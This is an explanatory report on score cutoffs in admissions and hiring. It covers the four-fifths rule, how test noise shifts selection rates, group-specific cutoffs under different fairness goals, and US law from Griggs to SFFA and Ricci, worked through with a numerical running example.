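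*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) tabulates the ratio of the minority group's selection rate to the majority group's for a range of score gaps and selection rates, assuming normal distributions with equal spreads. With a gap of half a standard deviation, the ratio is 0.38 when the employer selects 10 percent of the majority group, 0.62 at 50 percent and 0.87 at 90 percent. With a gap of a full standard deviation, the ratio is below the four-fifths threshold even when the employer selects 95 percent of the majority group. At New York's specialized high schools, the offer rate for Black test-takers is roughly 0.17 times the rate for everyone else.

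A test can also pass when an employer sets a low cutoff and fail when the employer raises it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports selection rates for hiring assessments by the company pymetrics that ranged from 52.5 percent for Black applicants to 58.3 percent for white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes. If the rates came from a single cutoff on normally distributed scores with equal spreads, the two groups' averages would be only 0.15 standard deviations apart. But an employer who used the same scores to pick the top 10 percent of white applicants would get a ratio of about 0.77 and fail. The real assessments may not fit these assumptions, and the rates pool many different jobs, which can hide gaps, according to the study. For example, the overall rates for men and women could match even if an employer recommended only men as doctors and only women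 as nurses.

The four-fifths rule may not flag the right cases. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares an employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 percent and 73 percent. The first employer fails because the ratio of its hiring rates is 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81, although the second turns away many more Black applicants who would have been hired at the white rate.

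They also worry that an employer can choose a cutoff just to get a passing ratio. In the running example, an employer could screen applicants at −0.84, report a ratio of 0.8, and then interview only those who scored 1 or more. It would interview the same people as it would with a cutoff of 1.

Chance also affects the ratio when the numbers are small. Sackett and colleagues consider an employer that selects 30 people from 240 majority and 60 minority applicants. If the two groups' scores have identical distributions, the ratio still falls below 0.8 about 24 percent of the time. If the minority average is half a standard deviation lower, the ratio still reaches 0.8 about 11 percent of the time. Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically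 significant.

### What the common cutoff equalizes

A common cutoff does treat the groups equally in one respect. Someone of type t gets in if their test error is at least 1 − t, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, so

chance of admission for type t = 1 − Φ((1 − t)/0.5)

This formula does not include group, so in both groups the chance of admission is 16 percent at type 0.5 and 84 percent at type 1.5. This is *equal opportunity* at the admission stage. It depends on the error being equally large in both groups, which Emelianov and colleagues think is often untrue.

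The difference in selection rates therefore comes entirely from the mix of types. In A, 15.9 percent of applicants have a type of 1 or more, and in B, 6.7 percent do. A perfect test with a cutoff of 1 would admit only those people, and the ratio of B's selection rate to A's would be 0.42. Test error raises the ratio to 0.48 because it gives people below the cutoff a chance of admission, and they make up a larger share of B.

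Many researchers divide applicants into qualified and unqualified, and compare the share of qualified applicants admitted from each group. If "qualified" means a type of 1 or more, the common cutoff admits 78 percent of A's qualified applicants and 75 percent of B's. This gap can look like a small bias against B even though applicants of exactly the same type have the same chance of admission in both groups. It arises because B's qualified applicants are more often close to 1, where luck matters most. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this effect as *infra-marginality*. When the groups' distributions differ, a single cutoff will generally produce different error rates in each group, and equalizing those rates means treating some people of the same type differently.

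### How well qualified the admitted students are

The average type among admitted students also differs. For a normal distribution, the average z-score of everyone above z is the height of the curve at z divided by the share of the curve above z. Call this λ. Converting it back to a score and shrinking it towards the group's mean gives

average type of those admitted = m + reliability × σ × λ

For A, λ is 1.44, and the average type is 0.8 × 1.118 × 1.44 = 1.29. For B, λ is 1.81, and the average type is −0.5 + 0.8 × 1.118 × 1.81, or about 1.11.

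So B's admitted students are 0.17 less qualified on average, even though everyone faced the same cutoff. B's curve falls faster above the cutoff, so its admitted students score closer to it, averaging 1.52 compared with 1.61 for A. Multiplying that score difference by the reliability gives 0.07 of the gap in type. The other 0.10 doesn't appear in the scores, because B's applicants have slightly lower types on average than A's applicants with the same scores, as the shrinkage estimate implies.

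The gap among admitted students narrows as the cutoff rises, from 0.23 at a cutoff of 0 to 0.15 at a cutoff of 2. If the cutoff rose without limit, both groups' admitted scores would cluster just above it and only the hidden gap of 0.10 would remain. A college with a higher cutoff therefore has a lower selection-rate ratio but a smaller gap between its admitted students. A difference in admitted students' averages does not by itself show that B faced a lower cutoff.

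The averages also don't show how much luck affects who gets in. About a third of A's admitted students and 44 percent of B's have a type below 1. A college worried about this could look for a more reliable test.

### A noisier test for everyone

If the error's standard deviation doubles to 1 in both groups, the effect depends on whether the college fixes its number of seats or its cutoff.

With 100 seats and 500 applicants from each group, the cutoff has to rise from 1.22 to 1.59 because the noisier scores are more spread out. The college now admits 65 people from A and 35 from B, instead of 69 and 31, but the average type of its students falls from 1.38 to 1.05. The noisier test brings the groups' selection rates closer together by making admission depend more on chance.

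Lu and Smits prove that, at a fixed selection rate, scaling up the test error never improves the admitted group, whatever the distributions of types and errors. More noise raises the admission chances of everyone below a certain type and lowers the chances of everyone above it. Because the number of places is fixed, some places move from stronger applicants to weaker ones, so the share of admitted students who meet any given standard falls or stays the same.

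If the cutoff stays at 1 instead, the noisier test admits 24.0 percent of A and 14.4 percent of B. The ratio of B's admission rate to A's rises from 0.48 to 0.60, and the average type of those admitted falls to 0.92 in A and 0.61 in B. With a lenient fixed cutoff, however, more noise can raise the average type of those admitted.

For example, an exam that checks only for basic competence might have a cutoff of −1.645 in group A. A perfect test would pass 95 percent of applicants, and those who passed would have an average type of 0.11. With an error of standard deviation 1, only 88 percent pass, but their average type rises to 0.16. Most of the people the noise removes are only a little above the cutoff and well below the average of those who pass, so removing them raises the average. They were good enough to pass, though, and the noise also lets in some people below the cutoff.

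Lu and Smits measure the harm from noise by adding up the admission mistakes, weighting each by how far the applicant's type is from the cutoff. By that measure, more noise never helps at a fixed cutoff, even when it raises the average type of those admitted. They find that if types and errors are normal and independent, this average can rise only when a perfect test would admit more than about 80 percent of applicants, and it peaks when noise has cut the admission rate to 80 percent. If stronger applicants tend to have more favorable errors, the average can start to rise when a perfect test would admit just over half.

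For a selective college with ordinary test error, more noise lowers the average ability of admitted students under either policy. The exception matters for licensing exams and minimum standards, where most people pass. There, a rise in the average ability of those who pass may mean that the test has become a less accurate measure of competence.

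## Choosing group-specific cutoffs for a stated goal

A college can fill the same number of seats with many different pairs of cutoffs, and using the same cutoff for both groups is one of them. It can always raise the cutoff for group A a little, lower it for group B, and admit as many students as before. Which pair it should choose depends on its goal, and most proposed goals determine a single pair. The law may forbid some pairs, but the college still needs to know what each would do.

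Suppose the running example has 500 applicants from each group. A common cutoff of 1 admits 93 from A and 45 from B, which fills 138 seats. The table shows how a college would fill those seats under five goals. The fifth column gives the shrinkage estimate (the best guess of type) for applicants who score exactly at their group's cutoff.

| Goal | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | B's share of seats | Estimated type at the cutoff (A, B) | Average type of those admitted |
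|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average type | 0.95 | 1.08 | 29% | 0.76, 0.76 | 1.234 |
| Same score for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.80, 0.70 | 1.232 |
| Same share of each group's applicants of type 1 or more | 1.02 | 0.97 | 34% | 0.82, 0.67 | 1.230 |
| Selection-rate ratio of 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 44% | 0.92, 0.54 | 1.204 |
| Equal selection rates | 1.22 | 0.72 | 50% | 0.98, 0.48 | 1.180 |

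### Admitting the strongest class

Suppose the college cares only about the average type of the students it admits. Under the common cutoff of 1, a marginal applicant's estimated type is 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B. The college can therefore raise this average by replacing a few B applicants who scored just above 1 with A applicants who scored just below 1. It should keep swapping until marginal applicants from both groups have the same estimated type, 0.76, which gives cutoffs of 0.95 for A and 1.08 for B.

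If the test is unbiased and equally noisy in both groups, setting the two estimates equal gives the distance between the cutoffs:

B's cutoff − A's cutoff = (1 − reliability) / reliability × (A's mean type − B's mean type)

Here the distance between the cutoffs is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The group with the lower mean faces the higher cutoff because a high score from that group is more likely to be partly due to luck. The distance shrinks quickly as the test becomes more reliable. With a reliability of 0.95 and a gap of 173 points between the group means, roughly the figures for the SAT, the cutoffs differ by 9 points.

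The college would find it hard to justify this rule to an applicant from B who scored 1.05 and lost a place to someone from A who scored 0.96. The rule also achieves almost nothing in this example. Compared with ignoring group membership, the college swaps five or six students and gains about 0.05 in type on each swap, which raises the class average from 1.232 to 1.234.

All this assumes an unbiased test. The earlier table on test bias showed that if the test understates B's types by 0.1 and B's mean type is −0.4, applicants with equal scores are equally strong on average. The common cutoff then gives the strongest class. If bias accounts for more of the score gap than this, the strongest class requires a lower cutoff for B.

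### Equal selection rates

To admit the same share of each group, the college puts both cutoffs at the same percentile. In the running example each cutoff is 1.09 standard deviations above its group's mean score, and 69 students get in from each group. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* notes that a college with this goal does best to keep the order of applicants within each group and rescale each group's scores to the same distribution. (It calls the goal "equal opportunity", which usually means something else.)

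Compared with the common cutoff, equal selection rates give places to 24 more applicants from B and 24 fewer from A, and the average type falls by 0.05. A lottery among all applicants would produce an average of −0.25, so equal selection rates keep about 96 percent of the test's improvement over a lottery. The drop is small because the students who gain or lose places are all near the cutoffs. Starting from the strongest class, moving the first seat from A to B barely lowers the expected type of the student in it, and moving the last lowers it by 0.5. The four-fifths ratio lowers the average type by a little more than half as much as equal selection rates do, and gives B 44 percent of the seats.

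The gap between the groups' admitted students grows much more than the average falls. Under equal selection rates, the average type is 1.43 for admitted students from A and 0.93 for those from B. This gap of 0.5 is as large as the gap among applicants, and up from 0.17 under the common cutoff. A larger gap matters if employers later draw conclusions from a graduate's group.

### Equal opportunity at admission

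When the test is equally noisy for both groups, a common cutoff already gives applicants of the same type the same chance of admission. Computer scientists often use "equal opportunity" in a looser sense. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed that, among people who turn out to have the good outcome, the same share in every group should receive the favorable decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to admissions. Among applicants who eventually earn a degree, the college should have admitted the same share from each racial group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe it as equal false positive rates because their example is a court predicting crimes. Among defendants who would not commit a crime, judges should detain the same share from each group.

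If a type of 1 or more counts as qualified, the common cutoff admits 78 percent of A's qualified applicants and 75 percent of B's, as calculated earlier. Cutoffs of about 1.02 for A and 0.97 for B admit 77 percent of the qualified applicants in each group and raise B's share of the seats from 33 to 34 percent.

The adjustment is bigger if the bar for being qualified is lower. If a type of 0 is enough, the common cutoff admits 37 percent of A's qualified applicants and 29 percent of B's. Cutoffs of about 1.07 for A and 0.89 for B equalize these shares and give B 39 percent of the seats. If the bar is so low that everyone counts as qualified, equalizing the shares means equalizing selection rates. So a college that adopts this goal has to defend its choice of bar. In practice, the outcome it chooses often sets the bar, since earning a degree anywhere is a much lower standard than earning one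 at that college with honors.

The looser goal also conflicts with the stricter one. With cutoffs of 1.07 in group A and 0.89 in group B, an applicant of type 1 has a 44 percent chance of admission in A and a 58 percent chance in B.

According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, Hardt and colleagues argue that the looser goal gives institutions a reason to collect better information about the group they judge less accurately. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates differ even when the information is equally good. In the records they examined from Broward County, Florida, the predictions separated future offenders from others slightly better among Black defendants than among white ones, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They also show that one could equalize the rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, until they were barely better than guessing.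 But the argument from incentives is stronger when the information is worse for one group.

### When only the test's error differs

In the earlier case, types have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, but the test error has variance 0.25 in A and 1 in B. A cutoff of 1.5 on the raw score admits 9.0 percent of A and 14.4 percent of B. A cutoff of 1.2 on estimated type also admits 9.0 percent of A, but 4.5 percent of B.

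These two rules admit different numbers of people. To compare them fairly, suppose the groups are the same size and the college has seats for 10 percent of all applicants.

| Rule | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Average type of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by raw score | 1.62 | 1.62 | 7.4% | 12.6% | 1.358 |
| Equal selection rates | 1.43 | 1.81 | 10% | 10% | 1.405 |
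| Rank by estimated type | 1.28 | 2.05 | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.421 |

Ranking by raw score favors the noisier group, and ranking by estimated type favors the less noisy group by the same amount. Equal selection rates lie in between, so imposing them raises the average type of those admitted if the school was ranking by raw score and lowers it if the school was ranking by estimated type. This explains two results that seem to contradict each other.

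In their 2020 paper, Emelianov and colleagues assume that the groups have identical normal distributions of quality and that the evaluator's scores are unbiased but noisier for one group. The evaluator picks the highest scores, either because it doesn't know how noisy they are or because it refuses to use group membership. If it selects fewer than half the candidates, it under-represents the group it measures more precisely, because fewer of that group's scores are extremely high by luck. If it selects more than half, it under-represents the other group. The paper's main theorem is that requiring equal selection rates raises the average quality of those selected, unless exactly half of the candidates get in, in which case it changes nothing. A weaker requirement such as the four-fifths rule never lowers average quality.

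Garg and colleagues find that the poorly measured group is under-represented. They also assume identical normal distributions of skill and a college that admits fewer than half of its applicants, but the college in their model knows how noisy its information is for each group and uses group membership to estimate applicants' skill. No quota can raise the average skill of admitted students in this model, because ranking applicants by the best available estimate already maximizes it.

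The proof in the 2020 paper depends on how far above the average each cutoff should be. In the table, where the average is 0, raw ranking sets both cutoffs equally far above it. Equal selection rates set B's cutoff 1.26 times as far above the average as A's, the ratio of the groups' score standard deviations. The best rule sets B's cutoff 1.6 times as far above, the ratio of the variances. Average quality rises steadily as the college moves from raw ranking towards the best rule, so stopping at equal rates achieves part of the gain (about three-quarters of it in the table).

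Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) cover both cases in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. They advise policymakers to find out first which kind of decision maker they have, which should be easy because only one kind uses group membership. They also prove a limit on how much a decision maker who already uses the best estimates can lose by equalizing rates. For the groups in the table, the limit is 12 percent and the actual loss is about 1 percent.

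They also point out that if a minority's scores are noisier, perhaps because evaluators have seen few of its members, raw ranking at a low selection rate over-represents it, and a quota would reduce its numbers. But they think an evaluator who is unsure about a group is more likely to discount its high scores, which leaves the minority under-represented, so a quota helps it. That seems right for a hiring manager reading unfamiliar résumés, but a college that mechanically applies a test cutoff is closer to raw ranking.

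The result that quotas raise quality depends heavily on the groups having the same distribution of types. Suppose that B has a mean type of −0.5 as well as a larger error. With seats for 10 percent of applicants, raw ranking admits 10.8 percent of A and 9.2 percent of B, while the strongest class would include 17.2 percent of A and 2.8 percent of B. Admitting both groups at equal rates would then move the college further from the strongest class. In this case, the 2021 paper's theorem guarantees that equal rates beat raw ranking only when the college admits fewer than about 4.6 percent of its applicants.

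The 2020 paper tests the theorem on real scores with artificial noise. It treats the grades of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam as their true quality, then adds random error with a standard deviation of 10 points for men and between 10 and 100 points for women. When the error for women was much larger than for men, equal selection rates raised the average quality of those selected by up to about 30 percent at low selection rates. When the errors were similar, equal rates lowered it by about 2 percent, because more men had very high grades. The experiment therefore supports the theorem when differences in noise dominate, but it doesn't measure how large those differences are in practice.

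None of the three rules gives strong applicants from B the same chance as equally strong applicants from A. With seats for 10 percent, an applicant of type 2 gets in as follows:

| Rule | Chance for type 2 in A | Chance for type 2 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by raw score | 78% | 65% |
| Equal selection rates | 87% | 57% |
| Rank by estimated type | 93% | 48% |

When the errors differ, no pair of cutoffs can equalize the two groups' admission chances at more than one type, because an applicant's chance rises more steeply with type in A than in B. Equal selection rates give B more seats than ranking by estimated type does, but many of those seats go to the wrong people. The average type of those admitted is 1.57 in A and 1.24 in B, consistent with Lu and Smits's result on fixed selection rates. Garg and colleagues say affirmative action can't fully solve the problem, for the same reason.

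Better information can solve this problem. In Garg and colleagues' model, how accurately a college can judge a group's applicants depends on the total *precision* of its information about them. The precision of each piece of information is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the precisions of independent pieces add up. The test in the example has a precision of 4 in A and 1 in B, so the college would need three more independent measures of B's applicants, each as noisy as the test, to judge them as accurately as A's.

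### Should everyone face the same standard?

Corbett-Davies and Goel make the best-known case for a single standard. Their main example is a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. If detaining anyone has the same cost and preventing any crime has the same value, the judge should detain a defendant when the risk of a crime exceeds the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the judge should detain everyone whose risk is above 50 percent. The defendant's group matters only where it helps to estimate the risk. A judge who used different risk thresholds for different groups could switch to a single one, detain fewer people, and prevent just as much crime.

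Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate the effect of equalizing false positive rates in Broward County, supposing that the best threshold is a risk of 25 percent. Equal rates would require thresholds of 17 percent for one group and 31 percent for the other. (The 2018 version of their paper gives the 17 percent threshold to Black defendants, but its argument only works if white defendants face the lower one.) Judges would then jail some white defendants whose risk is below 25 percent and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. Since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, Black communities would bear much of the harm from those releases. They conclude that such rules can hurt both groups.

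For a college, this argument supports one cutoff on *estimated type* (the first row of the first table), not one cutoff on raw scores. The two differ because a single cutoff on estimates requires higher scores from B's applicants. People who defend a common score cutoff as meritocratic don't usually want that requirement, and the calculation above suggests that they lose almost nothing by rejecting it.

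The argument depends on several assumptions, and Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss most of the objections themselves.

The first objection is that a college may want a diverse student body for its own sake, or because students learn from one another. They accept that this can justify different standards for different groups, since the value of admitting one applicant then depends on who else gets in. Nilforoshan and colleagues assume such a college values each applicant by their chance of graduating if admitted, plus a fixed bonus if they belong to a group the college wants more of. If we replace the chance of graduating with type, the college does best when estimated type plus any bonus is equal for marginal applicants from both groups. The bonus each rule implies is therefore the gap between the marginal applicants' estimated types in the first table. Equal selection rates are the best choice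 for a college that would accept a loss of 0.5 in type to admit a student from B instead of one from A. The four-fifths ratio implies a bonus of 0.38, and the common score cutoff implies 0.1.

I don't think a neutral-sounding rule lets a college avoid this choice, because every row of the table implies some value for a seat for B, even if that value is zero.

 The useful question is whether the college would defend that value if it had to say it out loud.

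The second objection to a single standard on estimated merit is that the estimates may be wrong, since they are only as good as the data behind them. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased outcome data perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. Suppose the scores in the running example are unchanged, but the gap exists because the test understates everyone in B by 0.5, and both groups have a mean type of 0.

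| Cutoffs (A, B) | Average type if the test is fair | Average type if the test understates B by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 1.08 | 1.234 | 1.377 |
| 1.00, 1.00 | 1.232 | 1.395 |
| 1.22, 0.72 | 1.180 | 1.430 |

If the test is biased, the ranking reverses, so equal selection rates produce the strongest class and the rule that looked best produces the weakest of the three. The two possible mistakes lower type by about the same amount, around 0.05, so a college that is unsure which explanation is true can't decide by choosing the less harmful mistake. The common cutoff is never the worst choice here, which is a reason to use it apart from neutrality. Emelianov and colleagues cite a similar 2018 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on the Rooney rule, which requires an employer to interview at least one candidate from an under-represented group. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the rule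 raises the expected quality of the interviewees if evaluators are sufficiently biased against the group.

Estimates can also be accurate on average and still unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that judges applicants only by their zip code. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the bank's estimates are right on average for both groups. But if Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with more defaults, the bank will refuse many who would have repaid and whom it could have identified from their income and credit history. Similarly, a college that makes no effort to measure group B's applicants well will estimate that nearly all of them are close to the group's average, and will reject most of the group's best applicants while applying one standard to everybody. A college can therefore defend a single standard much better if it has used all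 the information it could reasonably get.

The third objection comes from past injustice. If B's applicants are less prepared because their schools were worse, a single standard makes them pay again for something they didn't choose. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that differences between groups are often the product of discrimination, but they deny that this makes the estimates inaccurate, or that changing the estimates is a good remedy. They do accept that a policymaker may put one group's interests first when there isn't enough to go around, and that a bank might set different lending standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. (Different standards may also change how much applicants invest in preparing.)

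Arithmetic can show who gains and loses places, but this part of the dispute is about values. In the running example, equal selection rates give applicants from B 24 places that would otherwise go to the A applicants who scored between 1 and 1.22. Those A applicants didn't cause the injustice either. The result is acceptable to someone who thinks the college owes B's applicants a remedy, but not to someone who thinks each applicant is entitled to be judged on their own expected performance.

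The argument for a single standard also assumes that equally qualified people benefit equally from a favorable decision, an assumption that matters more for colleges than for courts. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that detention may harm some defendants, such as single parents, more than others, which could justify different thresholds. Admission may likewise help some students more than others. Nilforoshan and colleagues' model allows for this, since a rejected applicant may graduate from a different college. If B's applicants have worse alternatives, a college that wants to produce as many *additional* graduates as possible would lower its cutoff for B, even if it put no value on diversity.

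### Fairness rules that cost both quality and diversity

Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice is to keep estimation separate from policy: estimate merit as accurately as possible, then decide openly how to weigh it against other aims. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a formal reason for preferring this to a fairness rule. (The two papers share an author, Sharad Goel, and in 2023 Corbett-Davies and Goel published an expanded version of theirs with Nilforoshan, Gaebler and Ravi Shroff, so this isn't independent support.)

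Their college sees each applicant's test score and race and has a limited number of seats. It wants more of its students to graduate and a more diverse class. They consider several definitions of fairness based on cause and effect. One of them, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires the college to admit the same share of each group's applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group's applicants who would not.

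The running example shows the problem if we assume that exactly the applicants with a type of 1 or more would graduate. The cutoffs of 1.02 and 0.97 meet the first requirement, but they fail the second because they admit 6.9 percent of A's unqualified applicants and only 4.7 percent of B's. No other pair that fills the same seats meets the first requirement, so no such pair meets both. To satisfy both requirements, the college has to abandon cutoffs, for instance by admitting some B applicants with low scores while rejecting others with higher scores.

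Anyone who cares about either goal should object to that. If the college swapped a low-scoring B applicant for a higher-scoring one, it would have just as many students from B and a stronger class. It could then give up part of that gain to admit more students from B, and still do better on both goals than under the fairness rule.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a result that covers all the causal definitions of fairness they consider. For almost every distribution of applicants, in a precise mathematical sense, any policy that satisfies one of these definitions has an alternative that everyone who values academic preparation and diversity, or values one and is indifferent to the other, would prefer. Under one prominent definition, the only policies that comply admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications or group.

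The theorem isn't an argument against every rule in the first table. In the running example, each row gives B more seats than the row above and lowers the average type, so a college that wants more students from B could reasonably choose any of them. Only pairs of cutoffs that give B less than 29 percent of the seats do worse on both counts than some other pair. Equal selection rates and the four-fifths ratio therefore remain reasonable goals for a college that can use separate cutoffs and values a seat for B highly enough.

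## What the law allows

In the United States, a college or employer may generally use one score cutoff for everyone but may not set separate cutoffs by race, whether to equalize selection rates or to admit the strongest possible class. This rules out most of the cutoff pairs in the previous section when the groups are races.

| Rule | US college admissions | US employment |
|---|---|---|
| One score cutoff for everyone | Lawful | Lawful, but the employer may have to show that the test is job-related |
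| Estimates shrunk towards the average of the applicant's race | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Separate cutoffs by race | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Separate cutoffs by sex | Mostly unlawful, but Title IX, the law on sex discrimination in education, exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges | Unlawful, except on some physical fitness tests |
| Separate cutoffs by family income or school | Lawful, but disputed if the aim is to change the racial mix | The same |

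### Race in college admissions

In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA), the Supreme Court struck down the admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which counted race as one factor among many. The Court held that the programs had goals too vague to measure, used race against some applicants, relied on racial stereotypes, and had no end point. It called admissions zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others. The ruling binds public colleges through the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, and private colleges that take federal money through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Court did not address military academies.

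Fixed cutoffs by race were unlawful well before 2023. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court rejected the University of Michigan's practice of giving applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. A fixed bonus on a single scale is equivalent to a lower cutoff. In *SFFA* (2023), the Court ended the looser, case-by-case use of race that it had still permitted. The Court's objection to stereotyping also seems to bar colleges from marking an applicant down because the average for their race is lower.

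Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if they tie it to a quality such as courage. But the Court warned them not to use essays to rebuild the system it had just struck down. This limit is hard to enforce because a dishonest college could look only at race and later claim to have been looking for courage, as Fagan (2025) points out in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*.

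Proxies for race are a harder problem. Colleges may use family income, home language and parents' education, which all correlate with race, but may not choose them in order to exclude a race. Fagan finds no clear legal test for deciding when a proxy is not allowed. He proposes that if two rules predict academic performance equally well, the college should use the one whose variables act less as proxies for race. Two rules are rarely equally accurate, and for the other cases he suggests that lawmakers cap how much proxies may contribute.

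Courts have so far tolerated some race-neutral rules that change a school's racial mix. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The federal government now takes a stricter view. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the decision not to hear the Virginia case, but that dissent is not binding law.

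### The ban on separate cutoffs in hiring

Employers face a more explicit rule, Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids them to adjust applicants' scores, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies whichever group gains, so an employer may not lower B's cutoff to equalize selection rates or raise it to 1.08 to hire the strongest possible set of applicants.

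Physical tests are a partial exception. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who did 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may use different fitness standards for men and women if they reflect physiological differences and are equally hard to meet. In this report's terms, the court accepted that push-up counts understate women's fitness, so a man and a woman with the same count do not necessarily have the same type.

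Congress passed section 106 in response to a program that used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests developed in the 1940s by the US Employment Service, a federal agency working with state job centers. In the 1980s many state offices began using the GATB to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Ranking by raw score would have sent employers few Black or Hispanic applicants, so the offices converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). In the running example, a score of 1 would count as the 81st percentile for someone from A and the 91st for someone from B. Referring people from the top of such a list produces equal selection rates.

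In 1986 the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, William Bradford Reynolds, objected that the adjustment was illegal discrimination. The government asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the program. The resulting report, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor, recommended keeping the adjustment.

#### The argument for adjusting scores

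The committee estimated that GATB scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with job performance. It mainly argued that such a weak test makes many mistakes and that, among people who would do the job well, the test rejects a larger share of the lower-scoring group.

In the running example, suppose that job performance depends partly on type and partly on qualities the test misses, such as diligence, which are equally common in both groups. Suppose also that these qualities lower the correlation between scores and performance to 0.3. The groups' average scores are still 0.45 standard deviations apart, but their average performance differs by only 0.17 standard deviations.

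Among applicants whose job performance would be one standard deviation above A's average, 27 percent of those from A and 15 percent of those from B pass the common cutoff of 1. The rates differ because those from B owe more of their performance to qualities that the test does not measure. Scoring applicants within their groups and filling the same number of places would admit 20 percent of those from A and 22 percent of those from B.

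This is consistent with the earlier finding that a common cutoff gives people of equal type the same chance, because equal type and equal job performance are different standards when the test measures only part of what the job needs.

#### The objections

An employer sees scores, not future performance. In the same example, people who score 1 perform almost identically in both groups, with those from B behind by 0.03 standard deviations. The committee found that the GATB did not underpredict Black workers' performance, so the test passed the kind of check Cleary proposed. Both sides had their facts right, but the committee compared people who would perform equally well, while its critics compared people with equal scores. When groups' averages differ and the test is imperfect, a rule generally can't treat the groups alike in both comparisons.

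Linda Gottfredson, a researcher on intelligence testing, and other critics pointed out that a weak test also rejects capable white applicants who score badly, and that within-group scoring does not help them. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because the mistakes fall on people with low scores, and group membership is a crude way to find the ones who would have done well. The committee replied that the burden on minority groups as a whole was still real and that better tests were not yet available.

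The argument also depends on the performance gap being smaller than the score gap. The committee had data supporting this, but they came largely from supervisors' ratings, which are noisy and may be biased in either direction. The argument weakens as the test improves, so an employer who can improve the test has less need to adjust its scores.

Reynolds objected because he thought each applicant had a right to be judged without regard to race, whatever these numbers were. Congress adopted that position for tests in 1991.

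### When a common cutoff is unlawful

The same 1991 Act also pushes employers in the other direction, because it wrote *disparate-impact* liability into the statute. Under this doctrine, a neutral rule can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees more often than white ones. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway.

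A disparate-impact lawsuit under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, now has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

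The four-fifths rule from the 1978 guidelines is a rough screen for the first step, and a selective common cutoff easily fails it when groups' scores differ as much as in the running example. The cutoff's legality therefore depends almost entirely on the second step. Section 106 forbids separate cutoffs for each group, so an employer whose test fails the second step has to lower the cutoff for everyone, change the test or stop using it.

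Discarding test results because of their racial impact can also be illegal. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. The majority reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it certainly may not discard the test to get a better racial distribution. To discard the results, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. The low ratio was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative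 with less impact.

*Ricci* clearly allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Changing the outcome after people have taken it is much riskier.

Colleges face less legal risk from disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot bring them under Title VI, and the Office of Legal Counsel notes that the Justice Department moved in December 2025 to rescind the parts of its own Title VI regulations that covered unintended effects.

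### The federal retreat from disparate impact

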